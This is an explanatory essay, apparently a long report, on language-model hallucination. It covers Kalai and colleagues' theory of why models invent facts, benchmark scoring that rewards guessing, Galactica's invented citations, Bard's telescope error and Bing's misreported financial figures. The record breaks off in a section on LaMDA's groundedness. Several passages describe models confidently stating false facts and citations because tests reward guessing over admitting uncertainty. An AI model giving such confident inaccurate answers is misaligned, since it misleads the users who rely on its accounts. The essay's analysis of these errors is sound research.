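# Galactica, Bard and Mata v. Avianca as a baseline for hallucination in reasoning models

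## What confabulation is and why language models do it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and they have always given accurate and false answers in the same assured tone. In medicine, confabulation means a false memory that a patient reports in good faith, often after brain damage. AI researchers borrowed the word for a false statement, quotation or source that a model presents as fact. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the US standards agency's 2023 framework, defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". Most papers and courts use "hallucination" instead. Some people who commented on the guide objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to a machine, which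 is fair, though the same objection applies to "confabulation".

Three episodes made the problem famous. In November 2022, Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, produced false scientific text. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in its own advertisement. Later that year, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court fined lawyers who had filed court decisions that ChatGPT made up. People still cite these failures when arguing about whether AI systems have become more reliable, but that argument is hard to judge without knowing what kinds of error are involved and what causes them.

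### Four kinds of error

- A plain false fact: a chatbot gives 3 July as the birthday of a man born in autumn.
- An invented citation, which is a reference to a paper or court decision that does not exist: a chatbot credits the computer scientist Adam Kalai with a 2005 Harvard dissertation that he never wrote.
- A false quotation from a real source: a legal brief puts a sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to a judgment that does not contain it.
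- A real source cited for what it does not say: a brief cites a genuine ruling about a filing deadline as authority on an airline's liability for an injury.

The last two are both cases of a misdescribed source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) got the first two examples from DeepSeek's chatbot in May 2025 and reported them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Mata v. Avianca* contained three of the four kinds. The scholar Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases there. An invented citation is the easiest of these to catch because a search for the source finds nothing, whereas somebody has to read a misdescribed source to notice the error.

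Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that running the model again can change the answer. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time has a different fault, since it learned the mistake from its training text. This distinction is useful for building error detectors, but the broader sense is more practical for counting errors, because you can't tell from a false sentence in a court filing which mechanism produced it.

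### One process for true and false text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the "weights") so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for every token it could add, picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) call the result of this initial training, or pretraining, a base model. It is a rough chatbot that only predicts the next word, over and over. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly to reduce false answers.

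Nothing in that loop checks whether a sentence is true. Suppose the text so far is "Albert Einstein was born on". The training text contains the date many times, so one continuation gets nearly all the probability. For an obscure person, training makes a date likely in this spot, but no particular date. The probability spreads over many candidates, the program picks one, and the resulting sentence is as grammatical and definite as the one about Einstein. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

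Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any model that developers fit to the distribution of text, however the model generates its output. They therefore reject the explanation that models confabulate because they write word by word and can start a sentence they have no accurate way to finish.

### Facts that appear only once

That argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about what happens afterwards. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech.

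Spelling follows patterns, so language models stop making spelling mistakes as training goes on. They can't learn birthdays the same way, because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program learns to separate cats from dogs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however advanced it is, because nothing in a picture indicates the date.

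To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a quiz. Half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to label each one valid or not. Any base model can take the quiz: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

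Here the error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. So writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Nobody can recognise the right birthday of a person they have never heard of, for example.

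A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will face such a person. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, many others are probably missing from it, and the share of once-seen items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) first applied the idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

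The paper's example is a training text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. Suppose the text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Only one of 365 possible answers to each of these questions is right, so a base model that names a date will be wrong on about 20% of all birthday questions. The model can memorise a birthday from one mention, but the share of birthdays mentioned once is an estimate of how often questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

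The theorem subtracts some correction terms from the 20%. With N training statements the floor is

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For N = 100 million and δ = 0 that comes to about 18%. For N = 1 million it is under 8%, so the guarantee only has force for large bodies of text. The theorem has a ceiling too. In the larger example, some perfectly calibrated model gets by with an error rate of about 20.1%, so the floor is close to what a good learner can achieve.

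The result assumes that facts are arbitrary, with each correct answer random and independent of the others, so it doesn't apply to things a model could work out. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Real conditions break all three of these last assumptions, but the authors expect that to push error rates up, so they still regard the floor as a floor. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up on the 2023 framework, points out that the framework has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. A "fact" there is whatever the source of the training text could contain, so a model of Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, whereas a fact-checker would check whether the statement is true.

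The most important assumption is that δ is small. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small, because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. But a finished product need not stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never confabulates, and the theorem's lower bound doesn't constrain it because its δ is large. It abstains (declines to answer) far more often than the text it is supposed to imitate. A base model also abstains, but only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and not specifically when it lacks the information to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". The public mostly uses post-trained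 chatbots, which the lower bound doesn't constrain, provided that users will accept unanswered questions.

### Tests that reward guessing

The second half of the argument is that post-trained chatbots still confabulate largely because of how they are tested. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so abstaining is never the best strategy, however unlikely the model is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

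OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that lists only right answers would put o4-mini first, with almost three times as many wrong answers as its rival.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, a slip). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

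p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points, which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.75. At 90% confidence an answer is worth 0.6 points on average. At 60% it loses 0.6, and the model should abstain. The same algebra works for any t. Applied to the SimpleQA results, a penalty of 3 gives gpt-5-thinking-mini −56 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −201, so both would have done better to decline every question. Neither model had been told of any penalty, of course.

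Horokh and Rizzo describe a small experiment that illustrates the incentive. The researchers put each SimpleQA question twice to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and replaced a model's answer with "I don't know" whenever its two attempts disagreed. All four models abstained more and made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer right answers. The more cautious versions had higher net scores when the prompt stated the credit for abstaining and lower net scores when it did not. A developer who cares about scores without that statement in the prompt therefore has a reason not to make the model more cautious.

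This establishes that the incentive exists, but how much confabulation it accounts for is less clear, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause" the errors. Stating the rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were hardly responding to the stakes. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in a 2026 case study by Kalai and co-workers abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by never answering.

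### What retrieval and reasoning change

Retrieval means giving the model documents or search results to answer from, so that it does not rely on memory alone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that this leaves the model's weights unchanged. Retrieval directly addresses the problem of unseen facts, since a birthday missing from the training data may well be on a web page. But the model can still misreport the page. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text. Retrieval creates more opportunities for faithfulness errors. And when the search finds nothing useful, a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that legal research tools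 that use retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test queries.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This helps when the answer can be worked out. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK as two or three, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. But reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday. If the grader gives no credit for "I don't know", training rewards guessing, as leaderboards already do. Developers can choose a different reward, and *CalibraRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to discourage both wrong answers and needless abstentions. Such training is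 hard to get right. Among the earlier experiments that Moon surveys, one produced models that ignored the stated threshold, and another found that training can lead a model to abstain on everything.

So in theory, better training and retrieval could have made false answers less common, or rewards for guessing could have made them more common. To find out whether the error rate has risen or fallen since 2022, we need a rate from the early period, meaning wrong outputs divided by a stated total, to compare with later ones. Can we get one from Galactica, Bard and *Mata v. Avianca*?

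## Galactica and its invented scientific text, November 2022

Galactica's developers measured how often it named the wrong reference and published the results with the model. It became notorious for the scientific text it invented in a public demo that ran for about two days, but nobody counted those errors. The published rates therefore describe a narrower task than the one that made it notorious.

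### A language model in place of a search engine

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that scientists can't keep up with their own literature. Search engines find documents, but people still have to read and combine them. A model trained on those documents might write the review article itself.

The team trained models in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The training text was 106 billion tokens long, and 83% of it came from scientific papers. Most of the rest was computer code, encyclopaedias, textbooks and scientific databases. The corpus covered 48 million papers, but it held only the abstracts for about 40 million of them.

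Taylor and colleagues trained Galactica on a small, clean collection of text, going over it about four times, while other developers were training on vast, unfiltered scrapes of the web. They removed low-impact journals and entire fields, including psychology, economics and history, from one large source of papers. If language models made things up mainly because their training text was poor, Galactica should have done so much less than its rivals.

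Its most unusual feature was how it treated citations. In an ordinary paper, a citation is a bracketed number or a name and year, from which a model can learn little. Taylor and colleagues replaced each one with the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, placed between opening and closing markers. In the processed text of one well-known paper, for example, the phrase "long short-term memory" comes just before the marked reference "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". After training on millions of such passages, Galactica could suggest references. When a user typed a sentence followed by the opening marker, the model continued with a title and a surname.

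Galactica wrote paper titles token by token, like any other text, without looking anything up, so it could also write a title that no paper has.

Galactica used another pair of markers to enclose step-by-step working, an early and modest form of what reasoning models do now. It learned to do this from worked examples, not from reinforcement learning. With these markers, the largest model's average score on a set of mathematics questions rose from 35.8% to 41.3%, while the scores of the two smallest models in the comparison fell slightly.

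### How often it named the right paper

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica's citations in three ways. They gave the model 644 machine-learning methods and datasets and asked for the paper that introduced each. They did the same with 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics. Finally, they took 1,869 passages from papers held back from training, cut each off just before a citation, and checked whether the model supplied the original reference.

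| Share of references predicted correctly | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Best of three search systems | 30.9% | 17.3% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues took the last row as a sign that language models could supersede search for this purpose. But the percentages don't distinguish wrong papers from invented ones. A search system can only return entries from its index, so even its wrong answers are papers that exist, whereas Galactica's could be made up.

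How often did it do that? An appendix comes close to an answer. Taylor and colleagues trained two 6.7-billion-parameter models to compare titles with alphanumeric codes as a way of writing references, and sorted the results into correct, "hallucinated" and "incorrect". They don't define the last two, but "hallucinated" presumably means a reference that matches no real paper, and "incorrect" a real paper that was the wrong one. They also grouped the results by how often the data cited the right paper. These are some of the results for the model that used titles, on 1,705 methods and 4,735 datasets from machine learning:

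| Citations of the right paper | Methods: correct | Methods: hallucinated | Datasets: correct | Datasets: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 15.4% | 49.7% |
| 25 to 49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 44.6% | 27.4% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 6.1% |

The model invented a reference more than half the time for papers cited once, but rarely or never for the most cited papers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, although their theorem concerns facts absent from the model's training data.

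Identifying papers by codes instead of titles nearly eliminated invented references, but it made the model wrong more often overall. For methods whose paper was cited once in the data, the share of hallucinated references fell from 54.5% to 3.5%, while the share of references to real but wrong papers rose from 31.7% to 94.7%. Counting only invented citations would therefore have favored the less accurate model. Taylor and colleagues chose titles for Galactica because they gave better accuracy, and acknowledged that titles carried a greater risk of hallucination.

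The model also favoured heavily cited papers when predicting references. For passages from papers, Taylor and colleagues compared how often the corpus cites the references the model predicted with how often it cites the correct ones. The bias shrank as the models grew, but some of it remained at 120 billion parameters, and the team thought the model would probably need additions before anyone used it in production.

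### Other scores, and what they leave out

The team also tested Galactica's recall of facts other than citations. The largest model wrote the right formula for 68.2% of 434 equations when given their names, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It placed galaxy clusters in the right constellation only 24.2% of the time when given their names.

Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. Two larger general-purpose models, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19%. So the clean corpus helped a little at most, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone can't explain why language models do poorly on this test.

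These figures measure how often Galactica named the paper that the original author cited. The misses, 63.4% on the passages from papers, are not a rate of confabulation. A miss may be a good reference, since several papers may support the same sentence, or it may be a real but irrelevant paper or an invention. The prompt also ends with the opening marker, so the model has to name something, whereas in free text it can make a claim without citing anyone.

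A model could name the right paper every time and still describe its findings wrongly. A literature review contains dozens of statements about what people found, when and by what method, and Taylor and colleagues did not report how often Galactica got such statements right. The samples of longer writing that they chose to print include a survey of self-supervised learning that cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning, although Rich Caruana's work on the subject dates from the 1990s.

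Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model card (fact sheet) that accompanies the download, describes the model as "often prone to hallucination" and adds that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this, especially for less cited concepts. It does not guarantee truthful output and cautions against production use without safeguards. These warnings are consistent with the appendix, but visitors to the demo may not have come away with the same impression.

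### Two days or three

Meta opened the Galactica demo on 15 November 2022. According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), visitors could type a prompt and get back a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

Accounts differ on whether the Galactica demo lasted two days or three, but they agree on the dates. It went online on 15 November and was removed on the 17th, two days later, so it was available on parts of three calendar days. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, refers to "three days of intense criticism" and says that Meta removed the demo "yesterday", which is the 17th if counted from 18 November. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica,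 the doomed model launched two weeks before* (2023) gives both 17 November and three days.

On 18 November, Meta said the Galactica demo would stay offline while the models remained available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). The same day, staff at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disabled the widget that let people try the largest model in a web browser.

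### What users got from it

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. In every case, he wrote, it was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some of the papers it cited did not exist. Galactica wrote each reference as a title and a surname, so it could attach a real scientist's name to an invented title. Black predicted that researchers would be cited for papers they had never written.

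Tariq Desai, head of data science at ExploreAI, asked Galactica for a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS. He told Analytics India Magazine that the text was wrong and that it "invented citations and research". The error was particularly bad because the answer is well known and a reader who trusted the review could come to harm. However, Desai also found the model useful for exploring mathematics.

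The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus obtained a Wikipedia-style article about himself from the demo and judged 85% of it incorrect. The published accounts contain no other percentage for the demo's output. Marcus's figure covers only that article, and the accounts don't include how he divided it into claims.

After the demo closed, people kept testing the downloadable models. The blog AI Weirdness described trying a smaller version and relayed an exchange in which two other experimenters had asked how many giraffes are in a mitochondrion. The model answered 1, which is a false claim even though the question is silly.

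Ars Technica reported that someone had used the demo to write a wiki entry about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Other users entered racist prompts and got authoritative-sounding text on those themes. In these cases the users supplied the false or offensive premise, and the model produced text to match. This is a real fault in a public tool, and it drew much of the anger, but it concerns which requests a system should refuse. The crushed-glass article is therefore mostly irrelevant to whether models now make things up less often, unlike Desai's review, which came from an honest question.

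The two complaints even conflict. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399*, which treats the whole affair as a single incident and lists three press and social-media reports, notes that the demo "sometimes produced bad science" and that it blocked queries on topics and groups likely to lead to offensive text. Stricter blocking would have prevented some of the racist articles but none of the invented references.

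### The case against and the case for

Black objected that the errors were hard to see. He predicted that grammatical, realistic text would slip into scientific submissions and that later papers would copy the false citations. He didn't think a warning about hallucination was enough. Marcus expected a "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation, and complained that Galactica could not check its claims online, which he thought a decent AI system would do.

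Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea, writing that language models have no access to truth or to any information beyond "the distribution of word forms in their training data". Eight months earlier, she and her colleague Chirag Shah had argued against using language models as search engines, on the grounds that people looking for information need ways to explore and make sense of it, not just an answer that a machine has matched or generated.

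Bender is right that nothing in Galactica checked its statements against the world. But word patterns can carry a good deal of information about facts, since the largest model named the right paper for 69.1% of the concepts from outside machine learning. Readers have trouble telling when it was wrong because the invented titles look like the right ones. Black's objection does not depend on whether models understand anything, and the appendix supports it. Galactica invented titles most often when the right paper was obscure, and few readers would notice that such a paper was missing.

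Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. He compared it to a driving assistant, which helps people but does not replace their own thinking. When the demo closed, he tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a driver can usually see when the car drifts out of its lane, but a reader has to look up a plausible reference to find out whether it exists.

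Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, partly defended Galactica in a letter published with *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*. He called the research impressive and supported the researchers, but he saw a risk of large-scale fakery and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo's release.

The most useful defence came a year later from Ross Taylor, the lead author, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2023). Taylor said that a team of eight, far smaller than competing teams, had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks". Galactica's training text included some question-and-answer tasks, but the team had not tuned the model afterwards to follow instructions. This matters for any comparison with later chatbots, which have been through post-training.

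Taylor also complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain, then conceded that "we should have known better". The complaint applies to the queries about giraffes and glass, but not to Desai's question about HIV, which is the kind of question a model for science should be able to answer.

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, went further, telling VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, and that Meta had made a "low-key release" of a research project. VentureBeat printed no figures for the first claim. The TruthfulQA scores support it weakly, but that benchmark mostly tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not whether it invents sources. Against the second claim, The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* reproduced a Twitter post in which Papers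 with Code announced that Galactica could "summarize academic literature" and "generate Wiki articles". People who asked it for wiki articles were using it as advertised. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, had the same weakness but was received far more warmly.

### What nobody counted

None of these accounts gives the number of prompts people ran in those two days, or the share of outputs that contained a false statement or an invented citation. Users posted what struck them as funny or alarming. A hundred bad screenshots would mean a failure rate of 1% if people had run 10,000 prompts, but 50% if they had run 200. Taylor said that one purpose of the demo had been to learn what scientific questions people would ask, so Meta may well have kept the prompts, but someone would still have to check the answers to calculate an error rate.

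Galactica's weights are still on Hugging Face under a licence that forbids commercial use, and in July 2026 the page for the largest version showed 701 downloads over the previous month. Taylor and colleagues limited that version to a size that a single server with Nvidia A100 chips could run, so a researcher could still give it a fixed list of questions and count the wrong answers.

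## Bard's error about the James Webb telescope, February 2023

Less than three months after Meta withdrew Galactica, a false sentence in an advertisement embarrassed Google even more publicly. On 6 February 2023, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced a chatbot named Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Google opened it to selected testers and planned a public release within weeks. Bard ran on LaMDA, Google's family of language models for conversation, and drew on information from the web. Pichai's first example of its uses was explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old.

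Google turned the example into a short animation and posted it on Twitter. In it, a user asks which of the telescope's new discoveries would suit a nine-year-old, and Bard offers three. According to Gizmodo's summary, the first two concern "green pea" galaxies and galaxies more than 13 billion years old. Engadget's *Google's Bard chatbot confidently spouts misinformation in Twitter debut* quotes the third in full. That answer falsely claims that Webb "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system", then explains the word "exoplanet".

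The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay tweeted a correction on 7 February, which the Guardian's *Google AI chatbot Bard sends shares plummeting after it gives wrong answer* (2023) reproduces. Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris, and described itself as the first to point it out. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, and by then the advertisement had more than a million views.

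### The first picture of an exoplanet

In April 2004 a team led by Gael Chauvin used the Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile, to look at 2M1207, a young brown dwarf. A brown dwarf is a body too small to shine by nuclear fusion as a star does. The team found a red speck beside 2M1207 that was more than 100 times fainter. The European Southern Observatory called the speck only a "Giant Planet Candidate Companion" in *Is This Speck of Light an Exoplanet?* (2004), because it could have been an unrelated object lying in the same direction.

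To find out, the team photographed the pair again in February and March 2005. The new images showed the two objects moving across the sky together, and ESO reported the confirmation in *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005). The planet, 2M1207b, has about five times the mass of Jupiter. NASA also recognises it as the first directly imaged exoplanet in *2M1207 b* (2010).

Webb launched in December 2021. On 1 September 2022, NASA published its first direct image of an exoplanet taken by the telescope, the gas giant HIP 65426 b (NASA, 2022). Astronomers had discovered the planet in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope and had already imaged it at shorter infrared wavelengths. The Hubble Space Telescope had also imaged other exoplanets before Webb did.

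### Did Bard garble a true statement?

Kan (2023), in *No, That's Wrong*, suggested that Bard may have erred because Webb had taken its own first picture of an exoplanet a few months earlier. He also reported that Bruce Macintosh, director of the University of California Observatories, suggested NASA's "ambiguous" press releases may have added to the confusion.

NASA's release of September 2022 makes this plausible. Its headline calls the picture Webb's first, but the text opens with "For the first time" and then says that astronomers had used Webb to photograph an exoplanet directly. This means that it was a first for Webb, but if the sentence is read quickly or without the rest of the text, it could seem to mean that no one had photographed an exoplanet directly before. The rest of the release removes the ambiguity by mentioning earlier pictures from Chile and from Hubble.

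When PetaPixel published *Google’s Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo ‘Fact’ in its Debut* (2023), typing "who took the first photo of an exoplanet?" into Google Search returned the same wrong answer. PetaPixel inferred that Bard was relying on whatever produced the answers in Search. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the underlying model in January 2022, eight months before NASA's release, so the model's original training text can't have included the release. If Bard used the release, the words came from a web search or from later training.

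However, this is a hypothesis, since Google's statement to the press gave no cause and none of the contemporary accounts shows what text, if any, Bard had retrieved. The model could also have combined "Webb", "first" and "exoplanet" without drawing on any particular document.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts hardly fits Bard's error, since the first picture of an exoplanet is a well-documented milestone. If Bard did misread NASA's release, it made a faithfulness error, so giving it more documents might not have helped.

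Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* blamed the problem on phrasing. That is too lenient, because Bard's sentence has only one natural reading, and a child who heard it would believe something false. Payload also wrongly wrote that nobody had imaged HIP 65426 b before Webb did.

*Fortune* also got the history wrong when it corrected Bard. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote on 15 February that the Very Large Telescope discovered the first exoplanet in 2004, confusing the first image of an exoplanet with the first discovery of one. Astronomers can infer a planet without seeing it, for example from its pull on its star, and had inferred nearly 150 by April 2005, according to *Telescope takes first image of planet outside our solar system* (2005). Gordon also misreported Bard's claim about taking the first pictures as a claim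 about discovering the first planet. A week earlier, Bove (2023) had correctly written in the same magazine, in *A robot’s $100 billion error*, that the Very Large Telescope captured the image in 2004 and that confirmation followed in 2005.

### What the $100 billion measured

The famous $100 billion figure is the approximate fall in Alphabet's market value on 8 February. Bove reported that the shares fell from $108 at Tuesday's close to around $99 by midday Wednesday. BBC's *Google's Bard AI bot mistake wipes $100bn off shares* (2023) put the day's fall at more than 7%. The headline of Olson (2023), *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, attributed the whole loss to the error.

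The fullest account of the day is Coulter and Bensinger's Reuters story, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They open by attributing the fall to the inaccurate advertisement and a company event that "failed to dazzle". At its presentation in Paris, Google did not say how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. The day before, Microsoft had shown a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used technology from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Alphabet had also just reported a disappointing fourth quarter, as advertisers cut their spending.

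Investors were therefore asking whether Microsoft could take business from Google Search, and the error was one piece of evidence. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought Google had neglected to put its AI research into its search product and was now rushing. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, said the concerns might be overblown. The error became widely known on the same morning as the Paris event, so it is impossible to tell from daily share prices how much each contributed to the fall.

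The loss was also less dramatic in context, because Alphabet's shares had risen 15% since the start of the year and a fall of 8% would still have left them about 6% up. Olson wrote that the fall balanced out by the close, which is hard to reconcile with a $100 billion loss. Coulter and Bensinger wrote that the shares were roughly flat "after hours", which probably refers to trading after the market had closed.

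Even if the error had caused the entire fall in Alphabet's market value, the amount lost would not measure how bad the error was, because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. Galactica's false review of whether HIV causes AIDS could have done a reader far more harm than a mistake about telescopes, but it didn't threaten a business the size of Google Search.

### Microsoft's demonstration, the day before

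Bing's demonstration on 7 February contained many more errors than Bard's advertisement, but almost nobody noticed for six days. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, then described them in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). According to CNBC's *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, he had not been looking for errors at first.

The worst came when a Microsoft executive asked for the main points of a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap, and then for a comparison with its competitor Lululemon. Brereton checked Bing's answers against the companies' own reports:

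| Item | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, sales forecast | growth in the low double digits | decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

The 37.4% was Gap's gross margin before adjustment, but neither 5.9% nor $0.42 appears in its report. Some answers were right, including Gap's net sales and Lululemon's cash and inventory. A reader could not tell which answers were right without opening the documents.

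Bing also listed three drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner for pet hair: weak suction, noise and a short, 16-foot cord. The article it cited mentions none of these and is about a cordless model. Brereton first called the drawbacks completely made up, then added that a corded vacuum with the same name exists and may well be noisy. Bing had therefore probably described one product and cited a page about another. For nightlife in Mexico City, it recommended a bar and said it had no ratings or reviews yet, but Brereton found 500 reviews of it on Google.

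In most of these errors, Bing misdescribed a source. It had the right documents, or at least cited them, but gave figures and claims that they don't contain. For anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a financial report, this is a more serious failure than Bard's, because summarising a supplied document should be easier than recalling a fact.

The reaction to Microsoft's errors was far milder. Its shares rose around 3% on 8 February, while the errors in its demonstration were still unnoticed, and Gordon reported no fall after Brereton's post. A Microsoft spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company expected mistakes during the preview and wanted feedback. Microsoft had already protected itself with a disclaimer that "surprises and mistakes are possible", quoted in The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023).

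Part of the difference is probably that Bard's error was easier to spot. An astronomer could recognize it immediately, whereas catching Bing's required checking Gap's accounts. The companies' positions also mattered, since Google had a dominant search business to lose and Microsoft was the challenger. Neither factor depends on how often the two systems were wrong.

### What Google already knew about LaMDA

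After the telescope error, a Google spokesperson promised that Bard's answers would meet a high bar for "quality, safety and groundedness". Pichai had made the same promise in nearly the same words when he announced Bard two days earlier. Quality, safety and groundedness are the three main measures in Thoppilan and colleagues' paper, and the results for groundedness were modest.

They define groundedness as the percentage of responses making claims about the external world whose claims authoritative sources can support. To measure it, the team had each model write the next response at 784 points in existing conversations on a variety of topics. Three paid raters checked every response, and the majority decided.

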